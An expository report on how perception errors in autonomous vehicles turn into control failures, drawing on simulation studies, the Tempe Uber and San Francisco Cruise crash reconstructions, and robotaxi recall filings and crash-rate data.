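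Phantom vehicles caused needless emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs, and most of these phantoms lasted less than 0.3 s. The controllers had no rule requiring an object to persist before they braked hard. Such a rule would prevent hard braking for brief phantoms but delay the response to a real obstacle. Overestimating distances by 20% delayed braking by 0.5 s. Underestimating them made emergency braking more frequent and slowed traffic.

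The exact percentages call for some caution because the baseline figures are hard to reconcile. The system was set to brake when a collision was less than 1.2 s away. It braked in 6.1% of normal runs, even though the lowest time to collision in any normal run was 1.6 s. The car's estimates may have been lower than the true values, but the paper does not explain the difference.

### Errors that the rest of the system absorbs

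Many perception errors have no visible effect on a vehicle's motion because trackers bridge short gaps in detection and a heavy car changes speed slowly. Full braking at 7 m/s² for one 0.1 s frame reduces its speed by only 0.7 m/s.

*ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) found this kind of tolerance in 2,400 experiments with random faults in a graphics processor, none of which led to a safety violation. About 1.9% of the faults corrupted the commands sent to the car. About 0.02% caused the system to misclassify an object, and no misclassification changed a command. With so few misclassifications, the experiments provide little evidence about what happens when a detector repeatedly assigns the wrong class.

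Better perception also changes relatively few decisions. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) tested two planners on 1,440 recorded situations, giving them the output of either a low-compute detector or a high-compute one. For one planner, switching to the high-compute detector changed the collision measure in only 24 situations, and made it worse in a quarter of those. Each situation was a single decision, so the test could not capture errors that build up over time.

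Deliberate attacks are a harder test. Researchers had shown that altering a stop sign's appearance can make a detector miss it, but they had usually tested the detector alone. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tested five combinations of a published attack and a detector in a complete simulated driving system. The most effective attack hid the sign in 71% of frames on average. The car still stopped correctly in every run, at 25, 30 and 35 mph. In each case, the tracker had registered the sign before the car had to brake.

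This result applies only to those attacks. When Wang and colleagues designed attacks with the whole vehicle in mind, the share of runs in which the car failed to stop rose by about 70 percentage points on average. Even without redesign, an existing attack that hid pedestrians led to collisions in about 47% of runs.

The experiment may also overstate how much the tracker helps. Wang and colleagues measured how often the detectors missed real altered signs at each distance, then randomly removed detections in the simulator at the same rate. The simulated misses were therefore independent of each other. Real misses tend to come in a row, which would make the tracker more likely to drop the sign.

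### Searching for failures automatically

Random test drives can miss failures that occur only from particular starting positions. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, developed a more systematic search and applied it to TaxiNet, the aircraft taxiing system. They divided the aircraft's possible positions and headings into a grid of about a million points. A flight simulator generated the camera image at each point, and they recorded the steering command that the network and controller produced from it. They then worked backwards from the positions off the runway to find every starting position and heading that would eventually lead there.

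The resulting map showed an unexpectedly large group of dangerous starting states in one part of the runway. There, the network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline, so the aircraft steered towards it. When Chakraborty and Bansal covered the marking in the simulated image, the aircraft taxied safely from the same position. It also taxied safely at night, because the marking was too dark to cause this error. Elsewhere on the runway, darkness hid the centreline and caused a failure that did not occur in the morning.

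The search took 6.5 hours. Simulating a full run from every grid point would have taken an estimated 67.5 days, because full runs repeatedly generate images of the same places. The advantage over random testing is smaller if the aim is to find a single failure. Random search needed an average of 145 simulations to find the side-marking problem, or about 15 minutes at six seconds each. But it would give only one example, whereas the map covers all the starting states on the grid.

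They also tested an indoor robot that used a camera to choose its route. It tried to drive through gaps too narrow for it, ignored a glass door and steered into one particular wall. Changing the wall's colour in the image corrected the last error. The search for failures took 6.5 days because the robot's state has five dimensions instead of three. People must also work out for themselves why a group of states is dangerous. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) used the failures found this way to retrain the taxiing system and to train a runtime monitor.

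### What simulators can show about real sensors

Simulators let engineers repeat a drive with only one thing changed, which is rarely possible on a road. The test that covered the runway marking is good evidence that the marking caused the simulated failure. It doesn't show that a real camera image would mislead the network in the same way, or how often an aircraft would be in that position.

*RECAST* (2026) tested one camera-based driving planner in simulations built from recorded drives and found that its results changed with the method used to draw the other vehicles. A simulated crash can therefore come from a badly drawn car that the planner would never encounter on a road. A simulation can also miss a real failure, because it may leave out the glare or dirt that causes a real detector to fail.

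Vehicle motion is another source of error. Aich and colleagues note that simulators simplify friction and momentum, and that CARLA does not include uneven surfaces such as brick roads or potholes. These affect how the car responds and how much its camera shakes.

Injecting errors directly into the controller's input avoids the need for realistic images, but engineers must know which errors real sensors make. Wang and colleagues obtained their miss rates by filming real signs at distances from 45 m down to 4 m. They filmed on sunny days, so the simulated drives contain no misses caused by rain or darkness.

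## Two crash investigations, second by second

Recordings from a crashed car show what its sensors and software did on a real road. Two crashes have public records detailed enough to show how information passed from the sensors to the brakes. One killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, and the other severely injured a woman in San Francisco in 2023.

### Tempe: 5.6 seconds from detection to impact

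On the evening of 18 March 2018, an experimental Uber car, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself along a dry, lit road in Tempe at about 44 mph (just under 20 m/s). A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, away from any crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system and take over in an emergency.

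According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 m away. It had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and the driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

Uber's software classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its class, such as following the lane. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, when the class changed, the software no longer used the object's earlier positions and so could not determine which way it was moving. Objects classed as "other" had no goal either, so the software treated them as stationary and disregarded them unless they were directly in the car's path.

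| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
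| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The woman's positions and the lane widths in the NTSB report suggest that she was walking at about 1.6 m/s. By 2.6 seconds before impact, the sensors had followed her for three seconds, and she had moved nearly 5 m sideways. A straight line through those positions would have led into the car's lane. The software never projected that path because it kept discarding the positions. When its classification of her stayed the same for a few tenths of a second, it predicted that she would follow the left lane, as a vehicle or bicycle there normally would.

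The NTSB is not entirely clear about why the system never classified her as a pedestrian. In one passage, it attributes this to the missing crosswalk and a design that did not account for jaywalkers. In another, it says the software could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of crossing mid-block. If the second account is right, a stable and correct classification might have been enough, because the software could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's observed speed and direction.

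### The one-second pause

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software treated the woman as a static object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her to the right, the direction she was walking. Three tenths of a second later, she was fully in the car's path and the car could no longer steer around her.

Uber's software treated this as an emergency, meaning a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a *jerk* (the rate at which braking builds up) above 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over. Uber called this pause *action suppression* and had added it because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently. The operator got no alert when the pause began.

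After the pause, the car would brake up to its limits only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow gently. In Tempe the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The car had already slowed by a few miles per hour, but only for a planned right turn.

Ganiuly and colleagues' simulated controllers had problems because they lacked such a rule, so waiting for a hazard to persist can be reasonable. But Uber's rule applied only to the most urgent hazards, where a one-second delay does the most harm.

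The recorded speeds also allow a rough estimate of the pause's effect. When the pause began, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact. Stopping in that distance required braking at about 8.4 m/s². Police tests at the site showed that the car could brake at about 9 m/s², but Uber's limit was 7 m/s². The jerk limit was an even greater obstacle, because at 5 m/s³ braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained. If Uber had removed the pause but kept both limits, the car would still have hit the woman at roughly 30 to 35 mph.

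Under those limits, the car needed about 41 m to stop from 44 mph, so it had to start braking a little over two seconds before impact. At that moment the software was predicting that a bicycle would continue along the next lane. Predicting her path about a second earlier would have prevented the crash. Braking as hard as the tyres allowed as soon as the software recognised the emergency might just have prevented it too.

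### Tests of what might have prevented the Tempe crash

The SUV came with Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals. The brake module also had no way to prioritize one system's braking commands over the other's if both sent them.

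Volvo simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and direction. Automatic braking started 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact. The car missed her in 17 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed the sensors worked ideally. In a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, a standard Volvo of the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

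The simulated Volvo system started braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. The main difference was that the Volvo system braked hard at once.

Uber made several changes before it resumed testing in December 2018:

- The software kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed.
- It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk.
- It no longer paused before emergency braking, and it braked even if that would only soften the impact.
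- The jerk limit rose to 20 m/s³.
- Volvo's braking system stayed on, and Uber's radars moved to another frequency.

Uber told the NTSB that removing the pause had not increased false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

Uber also ran a September 2018 version of its software on the sensor data from the crash. This version identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and started braking more than four seconds before that time. The NTSB notes that this version included other changes. Because it classified her correctly, the test doesn't show whether keeping her earlier positions would have been enough on its own.

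### Causes of the Tempe crash

The history reset fits the definition of an interface failure, since the sensors had supplied the positions and the software discarded them before predicting her path. If the software had kept them through each change of class, it could probably have predicted the crossing in time, even with the wrong class. A more stable classifier or a provision for jaywalkers might also have prevented the crash, but both are changes to a component. The disabled Volvo system is a second interface problem, between two braking systems. Uber later solved it by changing a radar frequency and setting priorities between the two.

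Most of the known factors in this sequence were design rules, including the reset, the treatment of "other" objects, the goals for each class, the pause and the braking limits. The unstable classification is the factor most likely to have come from machine learning. The NTSB describes machine learning as part of developing automated driving systems in general, but does not say how much of Uber's classifier was learned.

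The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down about six seconds before impact and up again about one second before. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. An alarm at the start of the one-second pause would have helped little, because she looked up at almost the same moment.

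Uber had made this kind of lapse more likely. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely checked the recordings. It had no safety division. It trained operators to watch for jaywalkers, whom they regularly encountered, but its software did not account for them. *What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024) cites an analysis that also found pressure to deliver a working system and a tendency to put normal performance ahead of safety. The NTSB also listed as factors Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the woman's decision to cross there, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgment.

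These causes are compatible with the interface failure. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* says that the danger from such a system's limitations depends on the redundancy around it. In Tempe, the reset would have been harmless if the operator had been watching the road.

### San Francisco: losing track of a pedestrian

The San Francisco crash involved a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) released Exponent's analysis, with many passages blacked out, along with a law firm's report on the company's dealings with regulators. Koopman (2024), of Carnegie Mellon University, combined the two reports' timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and reached more critical conclusions than Exponent.

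On the night of 2 October 2023, the robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a green light. A woman was crossing ahead of them against the pedestrian signal. She passed through the robotaxi's lane but stopped in front of the Nissan, which hit her.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her in the next lane |
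| −2.0 | The robotaxi starts to lose track of her |
| −0.78 | She lands in its lane, 6.6 m ahead |
| −0.3 | It classifies her correctly for the last time |
| −0.25 | It sends commands to brake and steer right |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 5.8 | It detects a fault in its own motion |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet (6 m) further on |

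The robotaxi had tracked the woman correctly for more than half a minute before the Nissan hit her. It accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was in its lane, because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. The prediction was correct, but Koopman argues that speeding up towards a pedestrian leaves less time to deal with surprises, and that California law requires drivers to slow down.

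About two seconds before the Nissan hit the woman, the robotaxi's predictions for the two were consistent with a collision between them. However, Exponent found that the planner checked only whether either might cross the robotaxi's path, not whether they might hit each other.

After the collision, the Nissan carried the woman on its bonnet and roof before she fell into the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi classified and tracked her only intermittently during this time. It finally braked because it detected that something was occupying the space ahead, without identifying what it was. This generic check triggered so late that the robotaxi had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her.

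Exponent wrote in its summary that the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's calculation that braking 0.78 seconds before contact would have prevented the collision. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, which left the robotaxi about 2.1 seconds to respond. Koopman also points out that the robotaxi could have stopped if it had braked the moment she landed in its lane, but that would have required an instant response. Slowing down after the Nissan hit her was a more realistic way to avoid her.

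Exponent also concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. It assumed drivers take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night. By its own figures, a driver at the fast end of that range who saw the Nissan hit her would have braked 0.9 seconds before contact, just early enough.

### A frontal impact recorded as a side impact

A frontal collision with a pedestrian should have made the robotaxi stop and stay where it was. Its collision detector registered an impact when sensor readings crossed a threshold, then used the latest tracking data to determine which part of the car had been hit. By then the woman was lying so close to the front of the car that the lidar detected only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The tracking data did not match her real position, and the detector classified the crash as a side impact.

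A quarter of a second earlier, the same software had braked because something was directly in front of the car. Exponent describes no step that compared the two conclusions.

The software was programmed to respond to a side impact by pulling over to the outermost lane, to get the car out of traffic. The robotaxi was already in that lane, but its map had the edge of the lane labelled incorrectly, so the software didn't register that the car was there. The car set off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping and reached 7.7 mph with the woman underneath. One of its side cameras showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them.

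The car stopped because its software treated a growing mismatch in wheel rotation as a vehicle fault, not because it recognised her. Her body was resisting the car's motion, and the left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. Koopman notes that if the software had not stopped the car, it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

### Causes of the San Francisco crash

Of the two crashes, the dragging is the clearer interface failure. The collision detector relied on a position that was no longer correct. If the tracker had marked that position as unreliable, or if the detector had checked it against the obstacle that had just triggered the brakes, the software could have kept the car still. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) partly supports this reading. It says an update to the collision detector alone would have kept the car stationary, but does not explain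 what the update changed. A correct map label might also have prevented the dragging, because the software would then have accepted where the car had stopped.

The first impact is harder to classify. Tracking a person tumbling over a moving car is difficult, but a better perception model might have done it. The planner could also have slowed down without knowing exactly where she was, if the tracker had passed on her last known position and the fact that it had lost her. Koopman argues that software should not "forget" a pedestrian whom another car has just hit a few feet away.

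According to Exponent, unstable classification did not contribute to the dragging, because after a collision Cruise's software treated every object that was not a vehicle as if it might be a person. Cruise had avoided the weakness in Uber's design that proved fatal in Tempe, but its software still depended on an accurate position.

The prediction model, which Exponent identifies as a deep-learning system, correctly predicted that the woman would clear the robotaxi's lane. The published version redacts much of how the perception software worked, but what remains suggests that the robotaxi chose between stopping and pulling over using fixed categories of object, impact location and severity. As in Tempe, the most harmful decision seems to have come from a rule acting on poor perception data. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed.

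Other people and decisions also contributed. The woman crossed against the signal, and the Nissan's driver hit her without braking and then fled. Remote assistants connected to the robotaxi within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. Koopman thinks it should have waited for their approval before moving. He speculates that Cruise designed it to clear the road quickly because earlier robotaxis had blocked traffic. After the crash, Cruise lost its permit to operate driverless cars in California, partly because it failed to point out the dragging in its first meetings with regulators.

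### How much one crash can establish

Each reconstruction proves that a particular chain of events can happen on a public road while the system reports no relevant fault, which a simulation cannot prove. Working out which event mattered most is much harder. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, summarises the Tempe crash as a breakdown between perceiving and acting, made worse by weak oversight. That description fits, but it doesn't separate the history reset, the pause and the braking limits, which each need a different remedy.

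*Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) uses the Tempe crash to argue for "what-if" tests, such as asking what would have happened if the prediction had always been right. The most informative test of the reset would replay the sensor data with the old classifier and change only the rule about earlier positions. Uber's replay changed many things at once. Cruise's claim about its update is closer to such a test, but it comes from the company itself.

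A single crash is also weak evidence of how often a failure occurs. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and the reset rule could have applied whenever an object's class changed, usually without consequence. Cruise estimated that its collision detector could contribute to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles. At the estimated rates, the chance of at least one such collision in five million miles is between about 5% and 39%, so this one crash can't show whether the true rate is nearer the high or low end of Cruise's estimate.

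The two records also differ in independence. The NTSB is a federal agency, although it relied on data and simulations from Uber and Volvo. Exponent worked for Cruise, and Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports Cruise released present the company as favourably as possible.

Neither crash shows whether learned perception makes interface failures worse. A hand-written rule also failed on Qantas flight 72, so any difference probably lies in how often perception errors trigger such rules. Testing that would require data on how often a learned classifier changes its label for an ordinary pedestrian, which an investigation of a single crash does not provide.

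## Recalls and fleet data

A company that finds a safety defect in vehicles or driving software used on US roads must file a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The report describes the defect, how the company found it and the remedy. For driving software, the remedy is usually an update, which the company has often installed before filing.

Recall reports cover more failures than crash investigations do, but in far less detail, and the companies write them. The form has a space for the cause, but Waymo, the leading US robotaxi company, left it empty or entered "not reported" in six filings between 2024 and mid-2026. Readers then have to infer the cause from the rest of the report. The remedy is often the best clue, because if changing the handover was enough to stop a failure, the failure was by definition at the interface.

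### Phantom braking

On Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla released new firmware to drivers who were testing an early version of its Full Self-Driving software. By the next morning, owners were reporting *phantom braking*: their cars warned of collisions and braked hard for no reason. Tesla did explain the cause, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021):

1. The car's computer has two chips, and one of them sleeps in certain modes while the car is parked.
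2. When the sleeping chip woke up, an error in the new firmware disrupted communication between the two.
3. The neural networks that process video on that chip then ran less consistently than they should.
4. With other vehicles nearby, the networks sometimes reported negative velocities for them, which set off the warnings and the emergency brakes.

Tesla did not define "negative", but it may have meant that a car ahead seemed to be reversing. Suppose two cars travel at 20 m/s, 30 m apart, so the gap is steady and there is no danger. If the networks estimate the front car's velocity as −5 m/s, the gap appears to be closing at 25 m/s, with a collision 1.2 seconds away, and emergency braking is the correct response to that estimate.

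The corrected firmware restored the link between the chips, and Tesla listed no change to the networks or the braking rules. This makes the fault one of the clearest interface failures on record. The fault affected 11,704 cars for about two days, and Tesla knew of no crashes. It began as an ordinary communication bug. Learned perception contributed when the disruption caused the networks to produce false velocities, which the braking system accepted.

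Phantom braking can also start with a wrong prediction. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled its software in March 2025 because it could brake needlessly hard. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Recall Over Braking Issue* (2025), one trigger was a cyclist in or near an adjacent crosswalk just after the Zoox vehicle's light turned green. NHTSA counted four collisions, three with injuries, and quoted Zoox's admission that the software "may have incorrectly anticipated a collision". It is unclear whether the prediction was poor or the planner overreacted to a reasonable one.

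### Predictions at odds with the observed motion

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards along the shared centre turn lane. The pickup stuck out at an angle into the next lane, where a Waymo robotaxi hit it from behind. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Both impacts were at low relative speed and injured nobody.

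In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo reported that its software may have wrongly predicted the pickup's motion. Waymo (2024) attributed this to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the truck and the pickup. It did not say what the software predicted, but prediction software commonly assumes that a vehicle moves roughly in the direction it points. Under that assumption, a pickup travelling at 10 m/s and pointing 15 degrees out of the lane would be expected to drift sideways at 2.6 m/s and clear half a lane in less than a second, but the real pickup stayed at the same angle without drifting.

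If Waymo's software made that assumption, each new observation of the pickup would have contradicted the last prediction. The car would have had the data to correct its prediction, much as Uber's car did in Tempe, and a prediction module that gave more weight to the pickup's recorded path could have avoided both collisions. Waymo fixed the problem with a software update but did not describe the change, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

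The second collision also shows how errors can repeat across a fleet. All 444 recalled vehicles ran the affected software, so a scene that caused an error in one car was likely to cause the same error in others.

Zoox recalled 270 vehicles over a related problem. At speeds above 40 mph, the software could assign too much confidence to an incorrect prediction of what another car would do, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025). An overconfident prediction gives the planner no basis for slowing down in case the prediction is wrong. More accurate predictions would have solved the problem, and accurate uncertainty estimates might have as well.

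### Forgetting what is out of sight

*Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an account of the recall filing in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, describes a crash on 8 May 2026 at an intersection where police officers were directing traffic by hand. A Waymo robotaxi correctly recognised an officer's signal to stop, and stopped. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer from its sensors. When the intersection ahead looked clear, the car drove on without permission and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind an obstruction.

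Waymo found that the software did not reliably retain an officer's command while the officer was hidden. Perception had read the signal correctly, and driving through a clear intersection is usually the right decision, but the software had no record that the order still applied. This makes it a strong case of an interface failure. Waymo began updating its cars in mid-September, four months after the crash, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, and finished on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

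In May 2025, after the Cruise crash in San Francisco had shown the danger, Zoox reported a similar weakness. A Zoox vehicle that was stopped, or about to set off, could lose track of a person lying right beside it and then drive away. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox argued that the risk did not arise at higher speeds, partly because a separate system detects impacts and alerts remote staff. Such an alert helps only if the car waits for a reply, which Cruise's car did not do.

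### Old rules and changed inputs

A utility pole is easy to see, and Waymo's software had detected the one that a robotaxi hit in a Phoenix alley on 21 May 2024. The car was pulling over at low speed with nobody aboard. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covered 672 vehicles, such a collision required four conditions at once:

- The pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
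- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

Waymo did not define the damage score. It is presumably an estimate of how much harm hitting the object would do, which would help a car ignore a plastic bag. According to Waymo's list, adding the hard edge to the map would have prevented the crash even without a change to perception. Waymo updated the maps and improved the software's response to poles.

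The blog post *the waymo utility pole crash* (2024) raises the question of how a low damage score for utility poles got through peer review, simulation and road testing. The problem may have been missed partly because a test had to combine all four conditions to reveal it. If each condition held independently in a tenth of encounters with poles, all four would coincide in one encounter in 10,000. The post suggests the car could have driven straight down the middle of the alley without trouble.

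Waymo's school-bus recall of December 2025 began with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed the component that predicted other road users' intentions. Drivers in the United States must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars also had a rule against impeding priority vehicles, including school buses. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as impeding it, and the car drove on.

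NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) states that the rule had existed before that release without causing this behaviour. The new prediction method may even have been more accurate on average. The combination caused the failure, and testing either part alone could easily have missed it. Waymo's remedy prioritised staying stopped for the bus over getting out of its way. The company linked the fault to 12 traffic citations and no collisions. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, including one while a student was still in the road.

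Waymo's explanation now looks incomplete. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked, because most of the violations under review had happened after Waymo finished installing it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The NTSB is separately investigating incidents in Austin, including two from January 2026. If the conflict between the predictions and the rule had been the only cause, an effective remedy should have ended the violations, so either the remedy worked only partly or the violations had other causes.

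### Filings that leave the cause open

Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles in May 2025 after 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributed the collisions to how the software detected the object "or" how it responded. A collision with a chain would be a perception failure if the sensors missed the chain, but it could be an interface failure if the tracker discarded the chain or the planner classified it as harmless. Waymo gave no breakdown, so the collisions can't be sorted into these categories.

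Its flood recall of May 2026 gives more detail about what the car detected. On 20 April, an empty robotaxi on a 40 mph road in San Antonio detected water that might be too deep to cross. It slowed down but kept going, and the flood swept it away. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles.

Slowing down is often a sensible response to uncertainty because it gives the sensors more time, but more time observing a flood's surface may not reveal its depth. If the software had estimated the depth but did not pass the estimate to the planner, the failure was at the interface. If it had no estimate, the planner could still have treated "possibly impassable" as a reason to stop. Waymo did not say what information the planner received. Its interim remedy kept the cars away from places and weather with a high risk of flooding on faster roads, without changing the perception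 software or the planner. NHTSA (2026) recorded the permanent remedy as still under development.

Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven into closed freeway lanes and work zones. The company tried three times in 2026 to prevent this, and more incidents followed each attempt.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drive past ramp closure signs into work zones in Phoenix |
| From 20 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has put measures in place to improve the cars' response to closures |
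| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software, and freeway service resumes from 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more cars enter closed freeway lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo restricts freeway operation to reduce the risk |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter a work zone marked with cones |
| 11 November | California bans Waymo from its freeways |
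| 19 November | Waymo files a second recall, covering 4,488 vehicles |

For the Phoenix events, Waymo reported that the cars did not recognise the closures. For the Bay Area events, it blamed a failure to recognise the work zone "and/or" a decision to prioritise avoiding other hazards. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, does not give a cause for each car. If a car recognised the cones but ranked another hazard as more urgent, the rule for weighing the two was faulty, whereas if it never recognised the work zone, the problem was in perception, unless another part of the system had information about the closure.

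The June update addressed both explanations. It improved recognition, changed the priorities and made the car slow down when it detected that it *might* be in a work zone. The last change improves the handover from perception to control by letting an uncertain detection influence the car's speed. The autumn events show that the update was not enough, but not which part fell short. Tiền Phong reports that the first eight cars failed to correctly identify lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or work vehicles, which suggests that recognition was still a problem.

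California's regulator imposed its ban because the incursions had continued after Waymo took corrective measures. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the regulator also cited a car that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles while they were slowing traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway service in other states too, and was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the November recall.

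The Zoox smoke recall of July 2026 looks more like a plain perception problem. On 20 June, an empty Zoox vehicle encountered heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene. Zoox recalled all 105 of its vehicles because the software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). Even here, a system can detect that it sees less than usual without identifying the cause, and that could be enough to make it stop. A week before the recall, the head of NHTSA had warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency workers, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

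### Waymo's crash rate

In December 2025, NPR reported Waymo's claim that, in the cities where it operates, its cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers and 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians. By June 2026, the company was claiming 92% for both, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. Its cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding about two million a week.

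The basic method is to divide crashes of each severity by the miles driven, then compare each rate with an estimate for human drivers in the same areas. A 91% reduction means that Waymo had nine such crashes for every 100 that human drivers would have over the same distance.

Most criticism of such comparisons concerns the human estimate. Police records miss many minor crashes, whereas robotaxi companies have to report even slight ones, so the human figure for minor crashes has to be adjusted upward. Serious injuries are more likely to be recorded. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars, and a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Waymo can withdraw its cars from conditions they handle badly, as it did with floods and freeways, while human drivers often keep driving. Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison at this mileage, since US traffic kills a little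 over one person per 100 million miles.

These objections could change the size of Waymo's safety advantage, but they probably wouldn't reverse it for serious injuries. Analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the company's claim to be safer than human drivers, according to NPR. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling. Its total crashes in Los Angeles still tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road.

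### How failures can recur while crash rates stay low

Crash rates exclude many of the failures behind these recalls. The 11 freeway incidents of autumn 2026 caused no collisions, and neither did the school-bus violations that Waymo linked to its August 2025 release. They were still dangerous, because a vehicle could have hit a worker or a child.

Measuring risk per mile also hides failures in rare situations. Waymo received its 12 school-bus citations in about seven weeks, during which its cars drove roughly 14 million miles. That is one citation per 1.2 million miles, but most of those miles involved no stopped school bus, so the chance that a car would fail when it met one was much higher. Calculating that chance would require the number of such encounters, which Waymo's filing does not include.

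Even failures that cause crashes can have little effect on the comparison with human drivers. Suppose three of Waymo's nine serious crashes in the example above were interface failures. Eliminating all three would raise the reduction in serious crashes from 91% to 94%. If none of the nine were interface failures, the figure would stay at 91%. A low crash rate is good evidence that a fleet is safe overall, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how much of the remaining risk comes from the interface.

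A long-run average also mixes many versions of the software. The school-bus fault came with one release, and Tesla's phantom braking appeared overnight. A company could add a serious fault to every car at once, and an average over 100 million miles would take a while to show it.

### Why the share of interface failures is unknown

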